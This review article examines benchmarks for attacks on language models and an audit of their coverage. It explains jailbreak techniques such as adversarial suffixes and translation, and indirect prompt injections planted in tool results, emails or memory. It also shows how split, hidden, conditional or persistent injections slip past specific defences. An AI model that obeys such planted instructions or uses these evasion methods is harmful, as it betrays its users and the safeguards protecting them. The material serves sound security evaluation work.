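# Do LLM attack benchmarks test only a few techniques and leave whole target classes out?

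## What LLM attack benchmarks measure and what coverage means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer chatbots train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and many now also connect the models to tools such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. Attackers try to get round the refusals or misuse the tools. An attack benchmark is a fixed set of attacks or attack goals, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare how well models or defences resist. The result is usually reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attack attempts that count as successful under the scoring rule. People often cite a low ASR as evidence that a model or defence is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on which attacks the benchmark includes and on who or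 what decided whether each attack worked.

### From an attack goal to a score

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out the procedure in a form that fits most text benchmarks. The researcher starts with a list of attack goals, which they call behaviours, and with an attack method. The method turns each goal into test cases, meaning prompts worded to get past the model's refusal. The model under test answers each prompt. A judge, usually a second language model, marks each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the ASR is the average of the marks:

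$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here $y$ is the goal, $g$ the attack method, $f$ the model, $x_i$ one of the $N$ test cases, $T$ the maximum length of the model's answer, and $c$ the judge.

A hypothetical benchmark has four goals: a phishing email, a forged reference letter, a libellous article and a password-stealing script. The attack method puts each goal in a fictional story and writes five versions of it, so the model receives 20 prompts. The judge counts four of the phishing emails, two of the letters, one article and no scripts as successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 7 out of 20, or 35%. But the attack succeeded at least once on three of the four goals, so a researcher who counts goals instead of attempts can report 75% from the same answers.

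Real papers differ in this way. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search algorithm that finds a string of mostly meaningless characters to append to a harmful request. One such string worked against GPT-3.5 on 47.4% of the test behaviours. When the researchers tried several strings in turn and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them worked, the figure was 86.6%.

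The invented 35% also includes unsafe answers that the model would have given without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by sending each harmful request both plain and disguised. Across eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be more robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised prompts or refused anything that looked like an attack.

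Then there is the judge. For Zou and colleagues an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, and sometimes a person had to decide. Mazeika and colleagues also accept a clear attempt, even if the resulting code would not run, because they want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its competence. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, think that this kind of rule flatters attackers. They reran an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, for which its inventors had claimed 43% success against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their own judge gives a graded score:

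$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Under this rule, a vague phishing email rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for persuasiveness scores 0.375, while a yes-or-no judge could give it a 1.

Judges also make mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. A judge that searches the answer for stock phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the best judge, Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. The HarmBench classifier agreed only 78.3% of the time, largely because it flagged harmless answers that resembled harmful ones. But Souly and colleagues tested the same classifier on other material and found almost no bias, so a judge's accuracy in one test doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another.

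Together, these choices produce large differences in ASR. Against the same model, the chat version of Llama-2-7B, GCG has an ASR of 56% in the original paper, 31.8% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench attributes its lower numbers mainly to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge.

### Targets, techniques and the attacker's position

The target is what the attacker wants to break. The technique is the mechanism by which the attack gets past a defence. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit of attack benchmarks, distinguish four targets, which they take from STRIDE, a standard list of threat types in software security:

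- **Safety bypass**, or jailbreak: a user gets a chatbot to write the phishing email that its developer trained it to refuse.
- **Tool hijacking**: an assistant with access to a bank account sends money to a stranger.
- **Information exfiltration**: a company's support bot reveals its hidden instructions, or a customer's records.
- **Service disruption**: a short question sends a model into pages of pointless reasoning, and the operator pays for every word while other users wait.

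Malware is a borderline case between safety bypass and tool hijacking. Iyer and colleagues call the attack a safety bypass if it succeeds once the model has written the malicious code as text, and tool hijacking if the model has to run the code. They draw the line there because a filter on the model's output can stop a safety bypass, while tool hijacking calls for limits on what the model's tools may do.

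Techniques are grouped by the defence they get past. Disguised text gets past input filters, and persuasion works against safety training. A request inside an image avoids safeguards built for text. An instruction falsely presented as coming from a higher authority disrupts the order of priority among the model's instructions, and planted text works because the model treats outside material as trustworthy. A model-internals attack acts on the model's weights, activations, output probabilities or routing, rather than relying on wording alone. Four targets and six techniques make a grid of 24 cells, each pairing one target with one technique.

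A benchmark can cover many harmful topics and still test only one kind of target. Maple and colleagues test eleven hazards, from hate to indiscriminate weapons, and treat them separately from the mechanisms of attack. On the grid, all eleven belong to safety bypass because the attacker wants forbidden text in every case. Adding a twelfth hazard would not test whether an assistant can be tricked into moving money.

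Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of somebody who plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while working for the user. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who asks an assistant for reviews of a dentist. One of the reviews is really an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the assistant books it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the underlying weakness to the fact that an LLM operates directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

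Direct and indirect attacks therefore need different threat models, which describe what the attacker wants, can see and can do. In a direct attack, the user can read each refusal and rephrase the request. The attacker who wrote the dentist review controls the text of one review, but not the name or rating beside it, and can't ensure that anyone's assistant will fetch it.

### Six benchmarks from 2023 and 2024

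Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench test set to try out GCG. Iyer and colleagues audited AdvBench and five successors from the following year.

| Benchmark | Source | Size | Attacker | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues | 520 harmful behaviours | The user | A reasonable attempt at the request |
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | 510 behaviours, 18 attack methods | The user | The behaviour or a clear attempt at it; for copyright, the protected text itself |
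| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | 100 harmful behaviours, 100 harmless counterparts, 4 initial attacks | The user | A harmful answer, as judged by Llama-3-70B |
| StrongREJECT | Souly and colleagues | 313 prompts; 17 methods in the comparison with human raters, 37 in the full run | The user | A graded score for useful, specific content |
| InjecAgent | Zhan and colleagues | 1,054 cases | A third party who plants text | The agent calls the harmful tool; for data theft it must also send the data out |
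| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | 629 cases | A third party who plants text | A program finds that the attacker's goal has been met |

Zou and colleagues describe 500 behaviours, plus 500 exact strings for the model to reproduce. The figure of 520 behaviours comes from Souly and colleagues, who also noticed that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench's 510 behaviours include 110 that come with an image. Its 18 methods include three versions of GCG and two of another attack, TAP, so there are fewer than 18 distinct ideas.

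The text benchmarks also reuse material from one another. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and StrongREJECT takes a tenth of its prompts from AdvBench. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no material.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools. Both get their totals by multiplication. Zhan and colleagues wrote 62 attacker instructions, 30 for direct harm such as unlocking a front door and 32 for stealing data, and crossed each with 17 user requests. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and paired every user task with every attacker goal within a setting:

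$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

An attack on an agent leaves traces, which make it easier to tell whether the attack succeeded. InjecAgent checks the agent's output for the harmful tool call. AgentDojo uses ordinary code to inspect the simulated inbox or account afterwards, because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool an LLM judge.

However, a low ASR can come from a model that obeyed the attacker but failed to complete the task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weak models often fail in this way. Zhan and colleagues address a related problem by excluding malformed outputs from their main rate.

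Researchers wanted common tests because earlier studies were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in prior work. They also showed that, under the older phrase-matching rules, changing only the maximum length of the model's answer could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Chao and colleagues complained that many researchers withheld their prompts or relied on commercial models that kept changing. The new benchmarks came with public code and data, and some were cheap to run. Souly and colleagues could test a dozen jailbreaks in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench within two months of its preliminary release.

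These benchmarks are still in use in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo as its main test for 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo has grown to over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as the standardised answer to fragmented testing. Researchers also still score new attacks against the old lists. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2026 attack with an ASR of 97.88% on AdvBench, a set of requests that was almost three years old by then.

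The newer MLCommons benchmark adds the plain-request baseline and more careful work on its judges, but it too tests only single text prompts from a user. Maple and colleagues state that it leaves out agents, longer conversations and attempts to extract hidden instructions.

### Cases, kinds and quality

A benchmark with many cases may still include few kinds of attack or measure each kind poorly, and the number in a paper's abstract is usually the number of cases. AgentDojo's original 629 cases contain 27 attacker goals. Its main comparison of models delivered every goal in the same generic wrapper, a message claiming that the attacker's task had to come before the user's. InjecAgent has more cases and more goals, but it also delivers all of them through tool results.

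Adding more cases of one kind of attack makes the estimate for that kind more precise, but it provides no information about kinds the benchmark leaves out. For example, StrongREJECT's 313 prompts are enough to estimate a single jailbreak's average score to within 0.05 with 90% confidence.

A benchmark can also include a kind of attack and measure it badly. Chao and colleagues report results for four attacks on Llama-2, all using the same 100 behaviours and the same judge. PAIR, in which a second LLM keeps rewriting the request, had an ASR of 0%, as did a popular hand-written jailbreak. GCG reached 3%. Llama-2 would have looked almost unbreakable if only these three attacks had been tested, but the fourth, which combines a prompt template with a random search for a suffix, reached 90%.

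The problem is worse for defences. In the same paper, Chao and colleagues tested several defences by replaying prompts that had worked on the undefended model, and they warn that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A proper test needs an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defence it faces. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to let others add such attacks, so two papers can both report "AgentDojo results" after running attacks of very different strength.

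Coverage is the share of defined attack categories that at least one benchmark tests. It depends on how researchers define and weight the categories. Iyer and colleagues get at most 25% for their three main benchmarks if every cell of their grid counts equally, and about 80% if cells with more known attack types count for more. Their measure is also generous, since a single attack method is enough for a cell to count as partly covered.

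## An audit of six benchmarks against a map of the whole attack surface

To find out how much a set of benchmarks leaves out, researchers need a list of attacks that doesn't come from those benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built one from the research literature, published it in May 2026 and revised it in June. They then checked which parts of the list the six benchmarks test. Their headline figure of 25% depends partly on how they organized the list, and their own table contradicts several of their claims.

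### From 932 papers to 507 categories

The researchers collected 932 English-language papers on LLM attacks and safety, dated from early 2023 to April 2026, from the *LLM Security Database*. Promptfoo, a company that helps businesses find weaknesses in their AI systems, runs the database. The researchers gave each paper to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, and asked it to list every specific, named attack. They told it to ignore defences, metrics, umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks" and anything that required interfering with a model's training. Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 of the papers and none that met the criteria in the other 69.

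Many of these mentions referred to the same attack. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated attack, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. Someone who read only titles could mistake a renamed attack for a new one. Iyer and colleagues merged the aliases using more than 50 hand-made clusters of names, and added rules to stop a specific attack like GCG from being merged into a general term like "gradient-based". That left 2,521 attack groups, 60.4% fewer than the number of mentions.

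The researchers then sorted the groups into categories, about 5% by matching names and the rest by having Gemini compare descriptions. They dropped 161 groups that were not attacks or were out of scope. They placed the other 2,360 in a hierarchy whose lowest level has 507 categories, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks, such as GCG.

The researchers defined the map's 507 categories themselves, and 401 of them contain at least one attack from the 932 papers. They added the other 106, about a fifth of the map, from the wider security literature or by reasoning about threats. One example is an instruction planted in a calendar invitation.

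The categories also differ greatly in size. Sixty hold ten or more distinct attacks each, and the largest, for adversarial changes to images, holds 126. The researchers recommend splitting that one into four. A count of categories therefore depends partly on how finely someone divided each area.

### Four targets and six techniques

Iyer and colleagues then placed every category on their grid, whose rows are targets and whose columns are techniques. The rows come from STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Safety bypass corresponds to tampering, tool hijacking to elevation of privilege, information exfiltration to information disclosure, and service disruption to denial of service.

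The researchers leave out spoofing and repudiation because they think neither applies to attacks on a model that is already running. For spoofing this is debatable. The standard attack in AgentDojo is a message written as if it came from the user, and when Debenedetti and colleagues put the wrong user's name in it, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 45.8% to 23.2%. But the attacker impersonates the user to get something else, such as a bank transfer, so it makes sense to treat spoofing as a technique rather than a target. Tampering is a looser fit, because a jailbreak gets a bad answer out of a model without altering the model or its data.

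To place an attack in a column, the researchers ask which perfect defence would have stopped it:

| Technique | The defence that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always keeps the right order of priority among its instructions |
| Persuasion | Safety training that social manipulation can't shake |
| Obfuscation | A model that correctly decodes every disguised form of text |
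| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on text, images and sound |
| Indirect injection | A model that always tells outside data apart from its user's and operator's instructions |
| Model internals | Protection built into the architecture, for example against leaks through side channels |

The rule is useful in practice because a developer who finds an empty column knows which defence nobody has tested. It also leads to some surprising placements. The researchers put GCG under obfuscation because it produces text that gets past input filters. It might seem to belong under model internals, since an attacker who runs it needs access to the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the prompt would change the output. But Zou and colleagues could use such strings against GPT-3.5, whose internals they couldn't see, which supports the researchers' choice. Still, GCG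 doesn't clearly pass their own test, because a perfect decoder would find nothing to decode in a mostly meaningless string.

The grid below gives the number of categories in each cell. The letters mark the cells that Iyer and colleagues count as benchmarked: H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
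|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

Safety bypass holds 377 of the 507 categories, or 74.4%. The 77 methods for generating attacks account for only part of this concentration. Even if all 77 were in the safety-bypass row, removing them would leave 300 of 430 categories there, or 70%. Obfuscation, persuasion and cross-modal attacks are almost entirely ways to get forbidden text out of a model, with 87% to 95% of their categories in the safety-bypass row. Indirect injection is just as concentrated in tool hijacking, which has 45 of its 49 categories. Instructional attacks are the only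 technique with a substantial number of categories for every target.

An attack with a zero on the grid may still be possible, and may already have been tried. The researchers mention a paper in their corpus that uses doctored video to make a model produce far too much output. This is service disruption through a cross-modal technique, but they filed it in a neighbouring cell. They attribute two other zeros to the need to defeat two defences at once. For example, text planted in a web page can get a model to write malware only if the model both treats the text as an instruction and acts against its safety training.

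### Where the six benchmarks fall

The researchers placed the benchmarks on the grid by reading their documentation. A cell counts as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if a benchmark has one to four methods for it. HarmBench reaches four cells, all in the safety-bypass row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo reach the same two other cells, because both plant instructions in tool results and include attackers who want actions and attackers who want data. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT reach only cells that HarmBench also reaches. Together, the six benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 (17%) if the two partly covered cells are excluded.

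At least one of the partly covered cells has a generous rating. The instructional cell's rating is based on three HarmBench methods, but one of them, Direct Request, sends the harmful request unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues include it for comparison with real attacks. It isn't designed to upset the order of priority among a model's instructions, which is what the column is supposed to be about.

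Iyer and colleagues emphasise that the benchmarks miss the whole service-disruption row and the whole model-internals column, which together make up nine of the 18 uncovered cells. They give less attention to the other nine, but those contain 45 of the 98 categories outside the benchmarked cells, and many of the attacks need only a text box. For example, a customer who asks a company's support bot for its hidden instructions is attempting information exfiltration by an instructional technique. An employee who talks an office assistant into misusing its tools is attempting tool hijacking by persuasion. The two agent benchmarks test neither attack, because the attacker in both is always a third party who plants text.

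The nine less prominent cells would also be easier to fill. A benchmark designer could add the support-bot case with existing methods, by writing the prompts and checking whether the hidden instructions appear in the answer. Service disruption needs different measurements, because such an attack can succeed even when the model's answer is harmless and correct. Iyer and colleagues sketch a benchmark for one of these cells, service disruption by instructional techniques, where they found 37 attack groups in 25 papers. It would record the extra text the model generates, the delay, the cost, the number of requests the system can still handle and whether the answers remain correct. It would also have to state the attacker's budget, for instance in queries per minute. A benchmark for model internals would need access to weights or activations, which prompt-only tests don't have.

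Safety bypass fell from 92% of the distinct attack groups in the corpus in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. All four targets grew in absolute numbers, so the smaller share for safety bypass doesn't mean researchers have lost interest in jailbreaks. The late-2023 shares are also based on only 42 papers, compared with 259 for early 2026.

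Iyer and colleagues suggest that the coverage gap may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing categories, tool hijacking and information exfiltration. But their own table shows that the benchmarks test one of six techniques in each category, so it would be more careful to say that research is growing fastest in categories where the benchmarks test only one technique.

### Two ways to weight the same table

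The six benchmarked cells contain 78, 108, 125, 53, 45 and 0 categories, a total of 409 out of 507, or about 80%. The same table could therefore support a reassuring claim that benchmarks reach four fifths of known attack categories or an alarming one that they miss three quarters of the attack surface.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because, they argue, the number of categories in a cell reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it, not how dangerous it is. On their account, service disruption has few categories because few people have studied it. Thorough testing of disguised text doesn't protect a company from an attacker running up its computing bill, however many categories of disguised text there are.

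This is a good argument against relying on the 80% figure, but a much weaker one for giving every cell equal weight. Equal weighting treats safety bypass by obfuscation, with 125 categories, as no more important than service disruption by obfuscation, with one. It also gives full weight to five cells for which the researchers list no attack at all. A cell's list may be short because there are fewer distinct ways to carry out that kind of attack, or because the attack requires access that few attackers have, which is plausible for many attacks on model internals. The researchers say the reason is neglect, but they don't test that against these alternatives.

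The 80% figure also overstates coverage because it counts every category in a cell as covered if a benchmark tests anything in that cell. In the researchers' procedure, each benchmark method corresponds to one category, so HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most about 18 of the 364 categories in its four cells, or 5%. Even if the 37 methods in StrongREJECT's full run and the four attacks in JailbreakBench all fell in those cells and no two methods overlapped, the three benchmarks together would reach fewer than one category in six. A few methods bundle several tricks, so the true number could be somewhat higher, but it would still be far below 80%.

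The breakdown by target is more informative than either total. The benchmarked cells hold 97% of the categories for safety bypass, 66% for tool hijacking, and none for information exfiltration or service disruption. Weighting the four targets equally gives an average of 41%. These figures don't account for how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. The table has no such data, so an operator would have to supply it. A company whose chatbot has no tools can ignore tool hijacking, but for a company whose agent pays invoices, it may be the most important row.

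### How far to trust the counts

Since a language model did most of the sorting, the researchers checked its work in several ways. Experts reviewed a sample of 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted by description and judged 184 of the placements correct (92.0%, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini had chosen the right branch of the hierarchy but the wrong category. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, at 73.3%, though only 15 of the sampled attacks were of that type.

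In a second check, two experts independently classified the same 115 attacks. They chose the same cell 86.1% of the time and the same category 70.4% of the time. One expert accepted Gemini's placement in 92% of cases and the other in 72%, because the second often wanted a more specific category. The 92.0% accuracy would probably have been lower with stricter judges. Disagreements about cells were most common for information disclosure (6 of 15 attacks) and service disruption (4 of 15), two rows where the audit found little or no testing.

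The researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify the 200 attacks again. It agreed with Gemini on the target 94.5% of the time and on the exact cell 80.5% of the time. Most of the disagreements about cells concerned the technique, most often persuasion versus obfuscation. So the row totals are more reliable than the column totals.

To check separately for attacks that Gemini had missed, an expert read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had found 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%, and had invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, even where the same paragraph described a famous one at equal length. One was PoisonedRAG, which plants false text in a collection of documents that a model searches. Because most well-known attacks are jailbreaks, these misses may make the share of safety bypass slightly too high.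 True recall may also be lower, because for eight of the 13 papers the expert saw Gemini's list before looking for omissions.

Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks by hand, separately from the sorting of attacks from papers, and they report no agreement figure for this step. An error by Gemini therefore can't change which cells the benchmarks cover, which they present as a strength. But the figure of 6 out of 24 rests on a handful of human judgements that nobody has independently repeated.

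The choice of papers is a bigger weakness. Promptfoo requires human approval for every entry and warns that recent papers may be missing, but it doesn't publish criteria for inclusion. It's also a commercial project, and OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company, a month before the researchers finished collecting papers. Nothing suggests that the acquisition affected the selection, but outsiders can't check.

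To see how representative the database was, the researchers compared it with an independent survey of attacks on AI agents. The survey cites only 26 papers within the database's scope, and the database contained only 8 of them. The researchers reply that their taxonomy includes all the techniques from the 18 missing papers, because other papers in the database mention them. That is reassuring about the list of categories but less so about the percentages, because a database missing most of these papers may well contain too few about agents. In that case, 16% would be too low for the recent share of tool hijacking.

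Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias of this sort would strengthen their case, because if the database has too many papers on popular subjects, the unpopular ones must be even more neglected than they appear. This assumes that the bias runs towards popular subjects. If the database is short of papers on some unpopular subject, that subject is less neglected than it appears.

The map is also deliberately limited to attacks on a model that is already in use. Gemini found another 414 types of attack on the training process, such as poisoning the training data or planting a hidden trigger, but the researchers excluded them because they involve a different kind of attacker. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that 25% is a share of only the attack surface at the time of use. The scope is also not entirely consistent. The researchers define it as attacks that need no access to the model's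 weights, but they keep six categories that require access to the weights or the hardware.

### Where the claims and the table disagree

Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells" and that none of them cross-checks another's area. But in their table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells, so the claim holds only between HarmBench and that pair. The full set of six benchmarks also overlaps a good deal. Four of them test safety bypass by obfuscation, and three test it by persuasion.

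The correction makes the benchmarks look more crowded together, which supports the researchers' main point but undermines another of their arguments. In the conclusion they say that three independently designed benchmarks converged on the same narrow slice with zero overlap, but benchmarks can't converge on the same slice without overlapping. The agent benchmarks also weren't fully independent, since Debenedetti and colleagues credit InjecAgent with the idea of pairing every user task with every attacker goal.

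The researchers count the cell for information exfiltration by indirect injection as fully covered by two benchmarks, but list no categories in it. They describe it as a gap in the corpus, meaning a coherent kind of attack that the literature happens not to contain. Yet InjecAgent has 544 test cases that plant instructions for an agent to steal data. The researchers most likely filed such attacks under tool hijacking, because the agent has to use a tool to send the data out. The cell adds one to the count of covered cells but nothing to the count of covered categories. Leaving out the five cells without categories gives 5 covered cells out of 19, or 26%, so the error has little effect on the headline figure. It has a large effect on the row for information exfiltration, where the category count implies that the benchmarks test nothing.

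The claim that none of the six benchmarks covers service disruption also needs qualifying. AgentDojo reports utility under attack, which is the share of cases where the agent completes the user's task correctly and does nothing for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this can measure resistance to denial of service. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. Iyer and colleagues list the correctness of answers among the things that none of the six benchmarks measures, but AgentDojo does measure it. However, no attacker in AgentDojo tries to stop the agent from working, and the benchmark doesn't report delay or running costs as results of an attack. A fair reading would give AgentDojo partial credit for one cell, bringing the total to 7 out of 24, or 29%.

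It is similarly unclear whether HarmBench covers information exfiltration. A hundred of its behaviours ask the model for copyrighted text, and Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the protected text appears in the output. The model can produce that text only because it memorised it in training, and the audit's taxonomy lists word-for-word recall of training data under information disclosure. One argument against counting these behaviours as exfiltration is that a published novel isn't secret. If they do count, HarmBench also covers that row's cells for instructional, persuasion and obfuscation techniques, and the total rises to 9 out of 24, or 38%.

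Iyer and colleagues make some smaller errors that don't affect the coverage figures. They say in their conclusion that service disruption has the highest share of novel attacks, but their own numbers put it at 34.3%, below information disclosure at 39.6% and attacks that interfere with how a model generates text at 41.5%. They also credit HarmBench with ten obfuscation methods but name only nine.

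### Which findings survive a different grid

The researchers accept that their grid is one of many possible designs, but argue that the coverage finding doesn't depend on how finely the grid is divided. They say that merging columns would raise the percentage and that splitting rows or columns "can only decrease" it. Neither statement is true in general. If safety bypass were split into two rows, one for help with crimes and one for misinformation and harassment, and HarmBench covered the same four techniques in both, ten of the grid's 30 cells would be covered, and coverage would rise from 25% to 33%. Splitting the service-disruption row instead would leave 6 of 30 cells covered, or 20%. The effect of a split depends on whether the row was better or worse covered than the grid as a whole.

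The instructional, persuasion and obfuscation columns are the obvious candidates for merging because the two language models confused them most often. Combining them into a single column for worded attacks leaves 16 cells, four of which are covered, so coverage is again 25%.

| Way of counting | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell equal | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Partly covered cells left out | 4 of 24 | 17% |
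| Service-disruption row split in two | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Cells without categories left out | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Model-internals column left out | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Safety-bypass row split in two | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| HarmBench's copyright behaviours counted as exfiltration | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Every target equal, weighted by category within each | average of four shares | 41% |
| Weighted by category, partly covered cells left out | 278 of 507 | 55% |
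| Weighted by category | 409 of 507 | 81% |

Reasonable choices produce coverage figures anywhere from 17% to 81%, so no single percentage from this table deserves much weight. It would be a mistake for a safety report to cite either 25% or 80% as a measured property of the benchmarks.

The model-internals column is empty because the filing rule puts GCG and HarmBench's other gradient-based searches elsewhere. Wherever those searches are filed, the benchmarks don't test an attacker who changes a model's activations while it runs, or one who manipulates the system that decides which model answers a query.

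Anyone can confirm the other findings without the grid by reading how the benchmarks work. Four of the six test only whether a user can get forbidden output from a model, and the two agent benchmarks use only text that arrives through a tool. None of the six includes an attacker who aims to make a model slow, expensive or useless. The finding that safety bypass dominates the literature depends on how researchers sort attacks and on which papers Promptfoo selected, but the margin is so large that moderate errors in either wouldn't reverse it.

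The audit can't establish that no tests exist for the missing classes. Iyer and colleagues looked at six benchmarks, the newest from 2024, and sometimes write as if these were the only standardised tests. Yet in their evidence on service disruption they cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 project that measures how ordinary prompts can push models into excessively long answers.

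## Audits within prompt injection and within jailbreaking

Iyer and colleagues count a cell of their grid as covered once a benchmark tests a few methods in it, so their audit can't show how thoroughly anyone has tested that cell. The covered cells all involve either indirect prompt injection or jailbreaking. Other researchers have since mapped each kind of attack in more detail and found that existing tests cover some forms of it more than others.

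### Nine ways in which prompt injections differ

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can classify a planted instruction from its wording alone. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has fallen for an attack if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The paper therefore classifies each attack together with the user's request and the system's rules on trust, tools and memory.

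They include a distinction only if no other distinction captures it and if it changes what a defence has to observe or control. This gives them nine two-way distinctions:

| Distinction | Usual form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An email from outside the company, which the system doesn't trust | The same email from inside the company, which the system trusts |
| Pieces | One web page contains the whole instruction | Two web pages contain half each |
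| Visibility | The instruction is in the text of a web page | It is in a comment in the page's code, which the browser doesn't display |
| Readability | The instruction is in plain English | It is in an encoding such as Base64 |
| Condition | "Forward this invoice" | "Forward this invoice only if the user asks to pay it" |
| Lasting effect | The agent forwards one invoice | The agent saves a rule to forward every invoice |
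| Topic | An advertisement replaces the summary of an invoice | The summary gives a lower total than the invoice |
| Effect | The agent pays an invoice that the user only wanted summarised | The agent writes the summary but reports $50 instead of $500 |
| User's task | The agent sends a report to the attacker instead of the supervisor | The agent sends it to both |

Many of the less common forms bypass a defence that can stop the usual one. A filter that reads each document separately may miss an instruction split across two documents, even if it would have caught the whole instruction in one. Limits on untrusted senders don't apply to a message from a trusted colleague's account. Some defences give the agent a task with a known answer and look for a wrong result, but an instruction triggered only by a payment request does nothing during that test. A check on which tools the agent uses won't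 detect that a payment the user requested has gone to the wrong account. All 18 forms, including the less common ones, occur across six documented attacks on real products.

Some combinations pass checks on both tool use and task completion. For example, planted text might ask the agent to add a line to its answer that recommends the attacker's address for technical support. An agent that complies uses no extra tool and still answers the user's question correctly.

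Memory can let an attack get past an information-flow defence, which tracks where text came from and limits what untrusted text can make the agent do. The defence can stop a planted email from triggering a payment immediately. But if the email gets the agent to save a rule in its memory, the agent may later read that rule as trusted guidance, and the limits would then no longer apply.

### What nine injection benchmarks contain

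Chang and colleagues labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Of the others, IPIArena draws on a public competition with 41 scenarios, and LLMail-Inject collects attacks on an email assistant from another competition. WASP tests web agents that use a graphical interface, and AgentPI focuses on attacks that manipulate the data an agent handles. The remaining four each study an unusual property: DualView covers trusted sources, StepJack covers attacks split into several pieces, Sleeper Memory covers poisoned memories, and Trojan Hippo covers memories that stay dormant until the user makes a related request.

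In most of these benchmarks, the typical attack is visible, readable, unconditional and in one piece, and it leaves no lasting change in the agent. Hidden, split, conditional and lasting attacks appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them. Attacks vary more in how they relate to the user's task. Those in AgentDojo alone vary a good deal in topic and in whether the attacker wants new actions or only altered content.

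The number of cases is a poor guide to this variety. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attack texts, but they all belong to four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and intended effect. AgentDojo has grown from 629 cases to 949 only because each of the 40 user tasks in its office workspace is now paired with 14 attacker goals instead of six. Neither AgentDojo nor IPIArena specifies which sources the agent trusts, so Chang and colleagues couldn't label the source of any attack in either.

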